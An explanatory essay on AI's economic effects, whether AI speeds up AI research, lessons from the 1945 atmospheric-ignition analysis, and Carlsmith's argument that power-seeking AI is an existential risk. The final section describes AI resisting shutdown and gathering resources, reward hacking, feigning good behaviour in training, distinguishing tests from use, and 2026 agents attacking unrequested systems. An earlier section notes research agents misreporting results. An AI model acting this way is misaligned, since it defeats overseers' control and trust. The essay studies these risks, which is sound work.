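The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of them used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. By December 2026 the figure had reached a quarter, and it was above 60% among computing and publishing firms, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Comparing these figures with earlier years is risky because the Bureau has widened its question, which tends to get more people to say yes. Until November 2025 it asked about AI in "producing goods or services",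 and since then it has asked about AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

Counting businesses also gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when it weighted firms by number of employees. Workers report more use than their employers do, perhaps because many try chatbots without any company plan. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) describes a survey in which about 41% of people used generative AI for work in November 2025. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

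Hardly any of this appears in profit and output figures yet. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour had risen 2.1% from a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range for the past two years. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

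AI's effect is easiest to see in investment. Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. Most of the spending goes on imports, which limits the benefit to the US. As in the Victorian railway boom, investors are spending on a complement in the hope of later returns, and their spending does not prove that the returns will come.

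ChatGPT opened to the public four years ago. Four years after the first power stations opened, electricity had not measurably raised factory output, so the missing productivity gains from AI are not evidence that it is unimportant. Nor are they evidence that it is important, because a technology that never became important would look the same at this stage. University of Sussex's *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* gives three ordinary reasons for such lags: the technology improves in small steps, the equipment gets cheaper only gradually, and firms take time to reorganise. AI is improving and getting cheaper quickly, but firms are reorganising much more slowly. An office that uses a chatbot to draft the same memos for the same committees has changed its tools but not how it works, like a factory that attached an electric motor to its old drive shaft.

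Some researchers argue that this slowness will limit AI's dangers as well as its benefits. That depends partly on whether AI has to spread through the economy before it can change much.

### A new electricity or a new industrial revolution

Carlota Perez, an economist who studies technological revolutions, doubts that AI is a new one. Perez (2024) places it within the computing revolution that began with the microprocessor in the 1970s. This view has some merit, since AI runs on chips, reaches its users over the internet, and learns from text that was largely online already. If Perez is right, AI has many of its complements in place and should spread faster than electricity did. But it would also be a late stage of computing, which would make the claim that AI is "more profound than electricity" hard to defend.

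Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argues in *The impact of artificial intelligence* (2023) that AI is already starting to become a general-purpose technology and could become a revolutionary one. Electricity and the digital computer are general-purpose technologies. They changed economies, armies and politics, but gradually and unevenly, and people went on doing most of the work. If AI eventually replaces human labour in most areas, the closest comparisons would be the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also use for their top level. The adoption figures are relevant to whether AI is becoming a general-purpose technology, but evidence of that doesn't establish that it will become a revolutionary one.

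AI could also have a very large effect without taking most people's jobs, by changing how people make discoveries. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argues that the essence of the First Industrial Revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention". Productivity rose slowly at first, but the new method raised the long-run pace of progress. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, describes this method as finding ways to turn scientific knowledge into useful products. Crafts thought AI might be the basis of a fourth industrial revolution because it too could make research more productive.

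That possibility is much more interesting than a cheaper way to write memos. It is also easier to test, since the companies that build AI do AI research every day and have a strong incentive to use their own product for it.

### Evidence that AI speeds up AI research

Besides writing code, researchers have to decide which experiments to run and what the results mean. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this judgement separately from coding. It used eight new problems of the kind that AI companies work on, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested could not write or run experiments itself, so it described each one in words to another AI system, which was the same in every trial. That system wrote the code, ran it on one high-end chip and reported the result. Each attempt had at most 40 hours of chip time. The 24 human experts,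 who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, had the same assistant and limits.

The main measure is how much chip time a researcher needs to reach a given score. If the best human attempt took 40 hours of chip time and a model reaches the same score in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, and one by a human expert cost $9,123. The multiplier for leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

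Other results in the paper are more modest. The quality of a model's final answer, regardless of how long it took, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers of two models fell by roughly half, although with so few problems that could be chance. Real research is more like the hidden version, because scientists aren't given a scoring method. Models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from a lucky run.

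An AI system sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by originality, and none contained a component that was missing from the published literature. The better ones combined or adapted known methods. The human experts produced no new ideas either, so this result doesn't show that AI can't have them. Forty hours on one chip may be a poor setting for new ideas.

TasteVal gives the researcher a problem, so it doesn't test the choice of problem. Other evidence suggests that people are better than AI at making that choice. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, showed models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance and an estimated 77% for other human researchers. *rTaste* (2026) cites studies in which AI research agents reported results that did not match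 their own code and were poor at judging when they had enough evidence.

*Does AI speed up research?* (2026) suggests how both sets of results could be true by comparing an AI agent to a robot that picks apples more cheaply than a person but reaches only the low branches. According to the paper, agents in March 2026 could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of a professional's work. Running the agent twice did not give two weeks' worth, because the first run had already found the easy improvements. Models have improved since March, so agents can probably find harder improvements now, but they will run out of those too unless they keep getting more capable.

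### The dispute about growth

Economists disagree enormously about how AI will affect economic growth. The best-known low estimate is by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He calculated it much as Crafts did for steam, by multiplying the share of work affected by the saving on that work.

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of work that AI could affect | 20% |
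| Part of it that firms could profitably automate within ten years | 23% |
| Share of all work affected (20% × 23%) | 4.6% |
| Saving in labour costs on that work | 27% |
| Saving in total costs, since labour is only part of the cost | 14.4% |
| Gain in productivity over ten years (4.6% × 14.4%) | 0.66% |

The inputs are now out of date. The figure for labour savings came from experiments with early AI tools, and the figure for the share of work worth automating came from research on computer vision. Neither covers agents that can finish a day's programming alone. But even if firms could profitably automate half of the affected work instead of 23%, and the savings were twice as large, the gain would be only about 2.9% over ten years, or less than 0.3% a year. A method that counts savings on existing work will nearly always give a modest result, as it did for steam.

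The method also leaves out AI's effect on discovery, which is its most important omission. Acemoglu expected little from that effect within ten years. Someone using the same arithmetic in 1800 would have been right about steam's effects over the next thirty years but would have missed the change in how people invented things.

Economists who expect acceleration put discovery at the centre of their models. They rely on a feedback loop called recursive self-improvement, which *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) treats as growth in the effective research workforce. Better chips have long helped engineers design better chips in a similar loop. Such loops usually fail to produce runaway growth because each new idea is harder to find than the last.

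*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) examines when the loop is strong enough to overcome this. The paper adds a second loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, complete automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce a "singularity", meaning growth without limit in a finite time, within six years. No real economy could do this, so the result is best read as extremely fast growth that continues until something outside the model stops it. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each of three loops could sustain acceleration alone: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for making more chips. These are the considered guesses of a research group that studies the question, and they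 apply only after AI research has been automated.

A more recent study tries to measure how close the loop is now. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out a condition for AI progress to keep accelerating without any extra people or computing power:

return to research × research gained from more capable AI × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

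Each round of improvement leads to a larger one if the product is above 1, and to a smaller one if it is below 1, in which case the process gradually stops.

They take the first term to be about 1, because algorithms and research effort have both grown roughly threefold a year. For the last term they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many tests. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points on this scale. The middle term therefore has to be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point of capability has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

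Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the real figure at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. By 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is too high, since people tend to overrate such help. But they expect the gain per point to rise as models improve, and they do not rule out crossing the threshold soon.

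TasteVal gives some support to that. Since December 2025 its multiplier has doubled with about every 4.6-point rise on the same index, which is about 16% a point and almost exactly the threshold. But the multiplier covers one research skill on small problems with clear scores. Research also needs people and chips, so the gain to research as a whole should be smaller. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, but they call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast.

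The two sides make different assumptions about bottlenecks. Suppose AI does nine tenths of a research project instantly, but the last tenth still takes a person as long as before. The project then goes ten times as fast, and making the AI better at its nine tenths can't speed it up further. The last tenth might be judgement about which problem to attack, or weeks of experiments on scarce chips. People who expect modest growth think some such bottleneck will persist, while those who expect explosive growth think AI will keep taking over more of the remaining work. In Davidson and colleagues' model, bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth as long as automation advances fast enough.

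Having more AI researchers would not necessarily get rid of the remainder. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects to models in which enough weak researchers equal one strong one. If that were true, enough first-year computing students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, whose work at OpenAI led to the GPT models, and hardly anyone believes that. Better AI models might still do work that extra copies of weaker ones cannot. Experiments are a harder limit, since even a brilliant researcher has to wait for chips to run them on.

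Outside the laboratory, there is more work that AI can't yet do. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews what would follow if machines could do essentially all work, including making more machines. Much of the economy is a long way from that. Kishtainy reports that the economist William Nordhaus devised tests for whether an economic singularity was approaching and found most of the conditions far from met. To do essentially all work, AI would have to learn tasks such as cutting hair and soothing crying toddlers.

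Unlike earlier inventions, AI might be able to supply some of its own complements, by writing the software a firm needs to use it or by designing better chips. A cart could not build its own road, and an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. If AI can supply most of its complements, the lags of 40 and 80 years are a poor guide to how fast it will spread. So far, the evidence that it can do so is much stronger for software than for anything else.

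But the research loop does not depend on the rest of the economy adopting AI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that improve AI from the broad ones that raise output elsewhere, and the loop requires only the narrow ones. AI could therefore improve very quickly inside a few companies while most businesses were still deciding whether to buy it. Low adoption elsewhere would then not mean that the most capable systems were advancing slowly, and a sudden jump in their abilities would leave less time to put safeguards in place.

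## The 1945 atomic bomb test: judging a small chance of total destruction in advance

In the summer of 1942 a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the bomb might set fire to the air. The bomb would be hotter than anything people had ever made, and if its heat started nuclear reactions in the nitrogen of the atmosphere, those reactions might spread around the world. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build the bomb, could not rely on trial and error, so they had to find the answer before the first test.

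### Why the air did not catch fire

When two nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough, they can fuse and release energy. They rarely do, because both carry a positive charge and repel each other, and only extreme heat makes them move fast enough to touch. Very hot air also loses energy quickly by giving off X-rays, which escape because the atmosphere is transparent to them. A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated patch of air passes this test:

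energy released by reactions ÷ energy lost as radiation > 1

J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to lead the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took Teller's question seriously enough to cross the country by train to consult his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion in stars, made a first estimate and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview that Horgan transcribed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

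Bethe (1946) explained the reasons to the public. A bomb contains a lot of inert material that absorbs heat, so the surrounding air reaches only about a million degrees, compared with about 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star. Even at the star's temperature, the most likely reactions would produce too little heat to replace what is lost, by a factor of at least 10²⁶ (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Stars keep burning because their radiation takes a very long time to escape.

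Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller gave the fullest calculation in a secret report in 1946, the year after the test, though Bethe remembered Konopinski working on the problem before the test. Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed that every contact between nuclei caused a reaction, and assumed the worst wherever else they were unsure. Energy losses still exceeded energy gains at every temperature they considered.

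They called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". It shrank as the temperature rose, to an uncomfortably small margin of about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. No bomb of the time could come near that temperature. Heating a large enough ball of air, 57 metres in radius, would have taken the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, while the 1945 test bomb held about six kilograms of plutonium. In a fireball that large, another effect would also have drained energy from the reaction.

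The report left open a remote chance that "some other less simple mode of burning" could keep going, and called for more work because of the "complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". It also warned that a reaction that died out after a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination.

Wiescher and Langanke (2024) recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator in the early 1950s partly to measure how readily nitrogen fuses, but did not tell the young scientists who used it why it wanted to know. Nitrogen turned out to fuse less readily than the report had assumed. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, about 2,500 times as powerful as the first atomic bomb, without igniting the atmosphere.

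### Compton's three in a million

The best-known figure for the risk may not have come from a calculation. It appears in a 1959 magazine feature that the novelist Pearl Buck based on a conversation with Compton. According to Buck, Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculation gave slightly less. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is one-ninth of Buck's.

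When the radiation physicist Horace Dudley revived the figure in 1975, Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". The 1946 report supports Bethe's claim that ignition was not a matter of probabilities, since it compares energy gained with energy lost and gives no probability. Compton may still have named a risk he was prepared to accept, since that requires no calculation. According to Wiescher and Langanke's summary of Compton's memoir, the two men concluded in 1942 that they needed more experiments.

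Bethe's "impossible" is stronger than what he said nearer the time. Soon after the war, Time reported that he told a Senate committee ignition "seems extremely unlikely". In the 1946 essay he called existing bombs "safe by enormous margins" but insisted on a fresh analysis before anyone tested an improved one. That level of confidence seems right for someone who had a good theory but no direct measurements.

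### When the calculation is wrong

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, American scientists detonated a new hydrogen bomb on Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. They expected a yield of 6 to 7 megatons and got 15, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected only lithium-6 to react, but lithium-7 also reacted and supplied much of the energy. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

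These were some of the world's best weapons physicists, working in a hard science on a test they knew to be dangerous. An error of that size would have eliminated a safety factor of 1.6 but made little difference to one of 10²⁶. Whether a margin is comfortable depends on how wrong the calculation could be, and it is hard to allow for a reaction that nobody knows is missing.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this into arithmetic, with Castle Bravo as one of their examples. A safety report gives the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. The reader needs the chance of disaster overall:

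(chance the argument is sound × chance of disaster if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × chance of disaster if it is flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. Its argument looks excellent, with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and even if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is only one in a thousand. Multiplying those two chances gives one in a million. The true risk is therefore about a thousand times the report's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw may even be too low, since Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones.

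The same allowance of one in a million would have raised a result just under Compton's threshold of three in a million to almost four in a million. A threshold that precise makes sense only if the chance of a mistake is even smaller than the threshold.

A later case shows that such flaws can go unnoticed. Before physicists at Brookhaven in New York switched on a particle collider in 2000, some people feared that it could create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of the same. One influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion a year, partly because natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Moon or the visible stars. The collider had run for five years before Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in this reasoning. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival so far is weak evidence that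 such disasters are rare. Their corrected estimate was lower than the original, so the mistake was harmless in this case.

One objection to Ord and colleagues is that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They answer that a pencil has no plausible way of doing so, and that not dropping it is just as likely to be fatal. They also point out that a second argument greatly reduces the doubt. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The physicists of the 1940s had something like a second argument besides their calculation. Bethe noted that the elements in air and water are also common in stars, where they would have burned up long ago if they reacted easily.

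For AI, the effect of this correction depends on the initial estimate. It greatly raises an estimate of one in a billion, barely changes one of 10%, and lowers one of 99.9%. It therefore counts against anyone who is nearly certain either that AI is safe or that it will kill everybody. It does not help settle the dispute between people who estimate the risk at 1% and people who estimate it at 20%.

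### Whether anyone could do the same for AI

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI with nuclear technology, the Industrial Revolution and the past fifty years of computing, and argues that all three comparisons hold. AI resembles nuclear technology in its consequences, because some failures might be irreversible and worldwide. However, AI does not share nuclear technology's physics, and this difference matters more to anyone hoping to repeat Bethe's calculation.

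The physicists had a tested theory that let them set an upper limit on how often nitrogen nuclei would react. The limit held despite the gaps in their knowledge of nitrogen, because nuclei cannot react more often than they collide. Nobody has a comparable limit for AI. Developers can predict fairly well how a model's performance will improve with more data and computing power, but they have no equation for calculating the most harm a neural network could do from a description of the network. Estimates of the risk from AI therefore rest on arguments about how such systems might behave and on people's judgement of those arguments.

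People have still asked for a number. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, calls the probability of losing control of superintelligence the "Compton constant", though it describes the story about Compton as apocryphal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wants AI companies to prove that they can keep the annual risk of losing control below one in a hundred million. In a statement quoted in Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, he described this as in line with the requirements for nuclear reactors. The reactor standard that Engels and colleagues cite is much looser, allowing damage to a reactor's core up to once in 10,000 years, but a damaged core is a far smaller disaster than the one Russell has in mind.

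The reasoning of Ord and colleagues implies that no company could honestly meet Russell's standard today. It would need an argument with less than a one in a hundred million chance of containing a fatal flaw, which the Manhattan Project could not have shown for its bomb either. Critics can fairly say that this demand amounts to a ban, though its supporters can answer that a company unable to show that its product is safe shouldn't be building it. Requiring companies only to publish their reasoning, with every assumption and gap listed as in the 1946 report, would be less ambitious but still useful, because outsiders could look for oversights like the one involving lithium.

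The timing also differs. The Trinity bomb test on 16 July 1945 lasted a moment, and afterwards everyone knew that a bomb of that size did not ignite the air. No single moment can settle the question for AI, because companies keep releasing new models, people connect them to new tools, and a model that does no harm in its first month may do some later. People therefore have more chances to notice trouble and stop than they had with Trinity, but there is also no fixed date by which they must calculate the risk.

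A few scientists and officials decided in secret, during wartime, to go ahead with Trinity, and everyone else at risk had no say. With AI, company executives make most of the decisions, in public but under commercial pressure. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing the passenger and two close relatives. The passenger can refuse, but people who never agreed to a gamble with AI cannot opt out of it.

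The person making the decision can also affect the estimate. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) recalls that before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price suggests a rough upper limit for AI of about one in ten million, the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight. But that limit is useful only if someone can tell whether the risk from AI is above or below it.

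AI is also harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. Bombs need uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and take large plants to produce, so inspectors can monitor the supply. A finished AI model is a file that people can copy easily, and Makrehchi thinks that treaties like those used for arms control may be too slow for it. The nearest equivalent to bomb material is the advanced chips used to train the largest models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes several proposals to control their supply, including "Chips for Peace", named after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Controlling chips could slow the training of new models, but it would do much less to limit copies of existing ones.

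Makrehchi is fairly optimistic because no past upheaval, including nuclear weapons, permanently escaped institutional control. That record is somewhat reassuring about AI's ordinary effects, but as evidence about extinction it has the same weakness as the collider report.

### The objection that AI is nothing like a bomb

Many critics reject the comparison because AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is a general-purpose technology. Hospitals, schools and shops already use it, and private companies develop most of it. A government that treated AI like plutonium would restrict many harmless uses. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, adds that AI is harder to detect and that people disagree much more about what its dangers are.

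Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the two things differ. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have handed dangerous nuclear work to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and one study in Hatz's review concludes that an AI agreement that freezes one country's lead would probably fail for the same reason. Hatz also sees a lesson in finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. This is reasonable, but it makes the comparison almost impossible to fault, since a comparison with shipping or farming might be just as instructive by the same standard.

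A narrower defence is that the comparison fits some uses of AI better than others. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) grants that no historical analogy captures AI perfectly, but relies mainly on nuclear arms control because the dangers of military AI are on a similar scale. This answers the critics on military AI, but not on civilian uses such as a chatbot in a dentist's office.

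The objection applies less to the ignition question than to arms control, because the ignition question is about whether to check for a fatal outcome beforehand, and a civilian product could have one too. But postponing Trinity for more measurements would have delayed a weapon, while postponing an AI model could also delay a medicine, because AI has many uses.

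## Joseph Carlsmith's six-step argument that AI could take power from humanity

No calculation like Bethe's exists for AI, so the case for existential risk rests on an argument about how very capable systems would behave. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote a leading version for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits the argument into six premises and gives each a probability, so that readers who reject the conclusion can say which premise they think is wrong.

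### The six premises

The argument is about AI systems with three abilities. They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out in pursuit of objectives. They also understand the world well enough to see how gaining power, for example by getting more computers or stopping people from turning them off, would affect those plans. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, can plan but lacks the third ability because it has no information about anything beyond the board.

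| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if the earlier premises are true |
|---|---|
| 1. It is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way, causing more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% |
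| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true, so Carlsmith can multiply them to get the chance of all six:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or about 5%

Carlsmith warned readers not to rely on this number. His own best guess varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and when he tried low and high figures for every premise, the results ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The trillion dollars of damage in the fourth premise is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, but it would still be a far smaller disaster than the one in the fifth premise.

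### Why almost any goal gives reasons to seek power

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any goal, so intelligence alone would not guarantee the good aims that some people hope for. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that tries to lose at chess. Greater intelligence would make it better at losing, but would not lead it to pursue winning or relieving poverty instead. The thesis covers only what is possible, though, and the systems that people actually build might still tend to have decent goals.

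The alarm comes from instrumental convergence, the idea that certain intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. A system is more likely to achieve its aim if it keeps running and nobody changes the aim. More money, computing power and technology usually help too. Russell's illustration is that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. A system could therefore resist shutdown and gather resources without fearing death or being greedy.

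Researchers at OpenAI saw a simple form of this when they trained two teams of AI players to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world of movable blocks and ramps. They rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks. When the seekers learned to use a ramp to climb over, the hiders learned to grab the ramp first and lock it away, though they had no other use for it. Carlsmith cautions that it is unclear how much planning these players did, and nobody was trying to train the behaviour out of them.

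Carlsmith focuses on power because other failures are easier to contain. Suppose an AI system runs an electricity grid for two towns and supplies only one of them during certain storms because of a flaw in its goals. People in the other town may suffer badly, but engineers can notice and fix the fault. If the system also broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or tried to keep the engineers out, the harm could keep growing because the system would be working against the people trying to stop it.

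Instrumental convergence is a claim about what to expect by default, and it could be wrong about particular systems. The grid system might plan cleverly for its favoured town but never consider plans that involved gaining power, because its training had discouraged them. Carlsmith says this would be great news, but he doubts that such training would be easy, since the system would have to understand that power would help it and still consistently ignore this.

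### How training could instil the wrong goals

Developers reward a neural network for some kinds of behaviour, rather than writing goals into it, and hope that it acquires the goals they had in mind. This can go wrong because the reward is only a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, developers rewarded an AI system for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race, and it learned to steer in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. In another, people rated a simulated hand on how well it grasped an object, and it learned to hover where it only appeared to grasp it.

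Faults like these are easy to fix if somebody can see them. But people want advanced AI partly because it finds solutions they would not have thought of, and the less they understand a solution, the worse they are at judging it. A supervisor who can't follow the work will reward what looks good, which might include a well-hidden shortcut.

A system trained with a perfect reward might still learn the wrong goal, a problem researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Suppose developers train a system to find the way out of mazes, and every exit in training has a green arrow beside it. The system may learn to look for green arrows instead of exits, and it will perform perfectly until somebody moves an arrow. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but it gave them desires for sex, safety and status, and people now use contraception to have sex without having children.

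Teaching a system what people want does not remove the problem, because a system can understand an instruction without having the goal of following it. If it has some other long-term goal and knows that its developers will release only a well-behaved model, behaving well in training serves that goal. Punishing it for lying might teach it to avoid only the lies that people catch. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) treats as a separate condition whether systems know that they are AI and whether they are in training or in use. Some models can already tell a test from real use, so that condition is at least partly met, though recognising a test is far from secretly planning to take power after it.

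### Why people might use such systems anyway

Carlsmith uses an analogy to explain why companies might release AI that could seize power, even though none would knowingly release a system that was about to do so. He imagines very intelligent chimpanzees who could design vaccines and win elections for anyone who hired them, but who would take power for themselves if they got a good chance. In a pandemic, somebody would hire them. Anyone who refused would lose to competitors who didn't, and each new job would give the chimpanzees more influence.

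The same pressure applies to governments. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that competition between the United States and China to build superintelligence first could lead both to neglect safety, and that the winner might then lose control of what it had built. They do not think China is determined to race yet, and they urge the United States not to provoke a race.

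Carlsmith expects people to catch weaker systems misbehaving first. These incidents, which he calls warning shots, are a large part of why he thinks humanity might well cope. After a frightening failure, governments could ban some systems altogether, and people have held back from technologies before, including human cloning. But people can notice a problem without solving it. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree about global warming in the 1980s, and the problem is still getting worse. Warning shots could also become rarer as systems improve, because a more capable system is better at predicting which misbehavior people would detect.

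*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a study of how AI disasters might unfold, expresses the problem as a gap. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) subtract people's ability to monitor and restrain AI from what AI systems can do:

gap = consequential AI capability − capacity for control

If capability grows faster than control, the gap between them widens. Neither quantity has an agreed scale, and a wider gap need not lead to disaster, since existing safeguards may be stronger than they need to be. The formula therefore only helps organise questions, and Carlsmith's fifth premise still depends on judgement.

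### What has changed since 2021

By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he wrote that the technology had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future and that no company, including his new employer, had an adequate plan for superintelligence. This statement is broader than the 2021 figure because it isn't tied to 2070 or to the six premises. He was about to accept shares in Anthropic, so his warning went against his financial interest, unless talk of danger helps AI companies sell their products.

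Events since 2021 have mostly affected the first two premises. It was reasonable then to wonder whether anybody could build capable AI agents, or would want to. Now several companies sell them. One can still doubt whether today's agents understand power well enough to meet Carlsmith's definition, but hardly anyone should now give these premises probabilities of only 65% and 80%.

The evidence on the third premise is mixed. Current models usually do roughly what people ask, but in 2026 AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. No AI system has caused anything close to a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, and the last two premises remain untested.

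In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith published his own estimates beside those of a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, usually over a few years. The company Good Judgment had asked them to assess his report. In May 2023 they gave the first three premises 80%, 90% and 58%, all higher than his figures, but gave the last three only 25%, 5% and 40%. They thought people would probably build such systems and find them hard to align, but expected people to contain the damage.

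Changing just two of Carlsmith's figures can move his result a long way:

| Change | Chance that all six premises are true |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Premises 1 and 2 raised to 100% | 10% |
| Premises 3 and 5 raised to 80% each | 21% |
| Premises 4 and 5 lowered to the superforecasters' 25% and 5% | 0.25% |

Making the first two premises certain only doubles the risk, so the progress of the past five years does not by itself turn a small risk into a likely one. The doubling is also too simple because it ignores the effects of when such systems arrive. If they arrive in the 2020s instead of the 2060s, researchers will have had less time to learn how to align them, and more years will remain before 2070 in which something could go wrong. But researchers now have real systems to study. The larger disagreements are about whether training will produce dangerous goals and whether people can stop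 a system that has them.

### The stronger claim of Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) state their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) is a shorter version of the same case, arguing that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. MIRI thinks governments could still prevent anyone from building it, so this is not a forecast that everyone will die.

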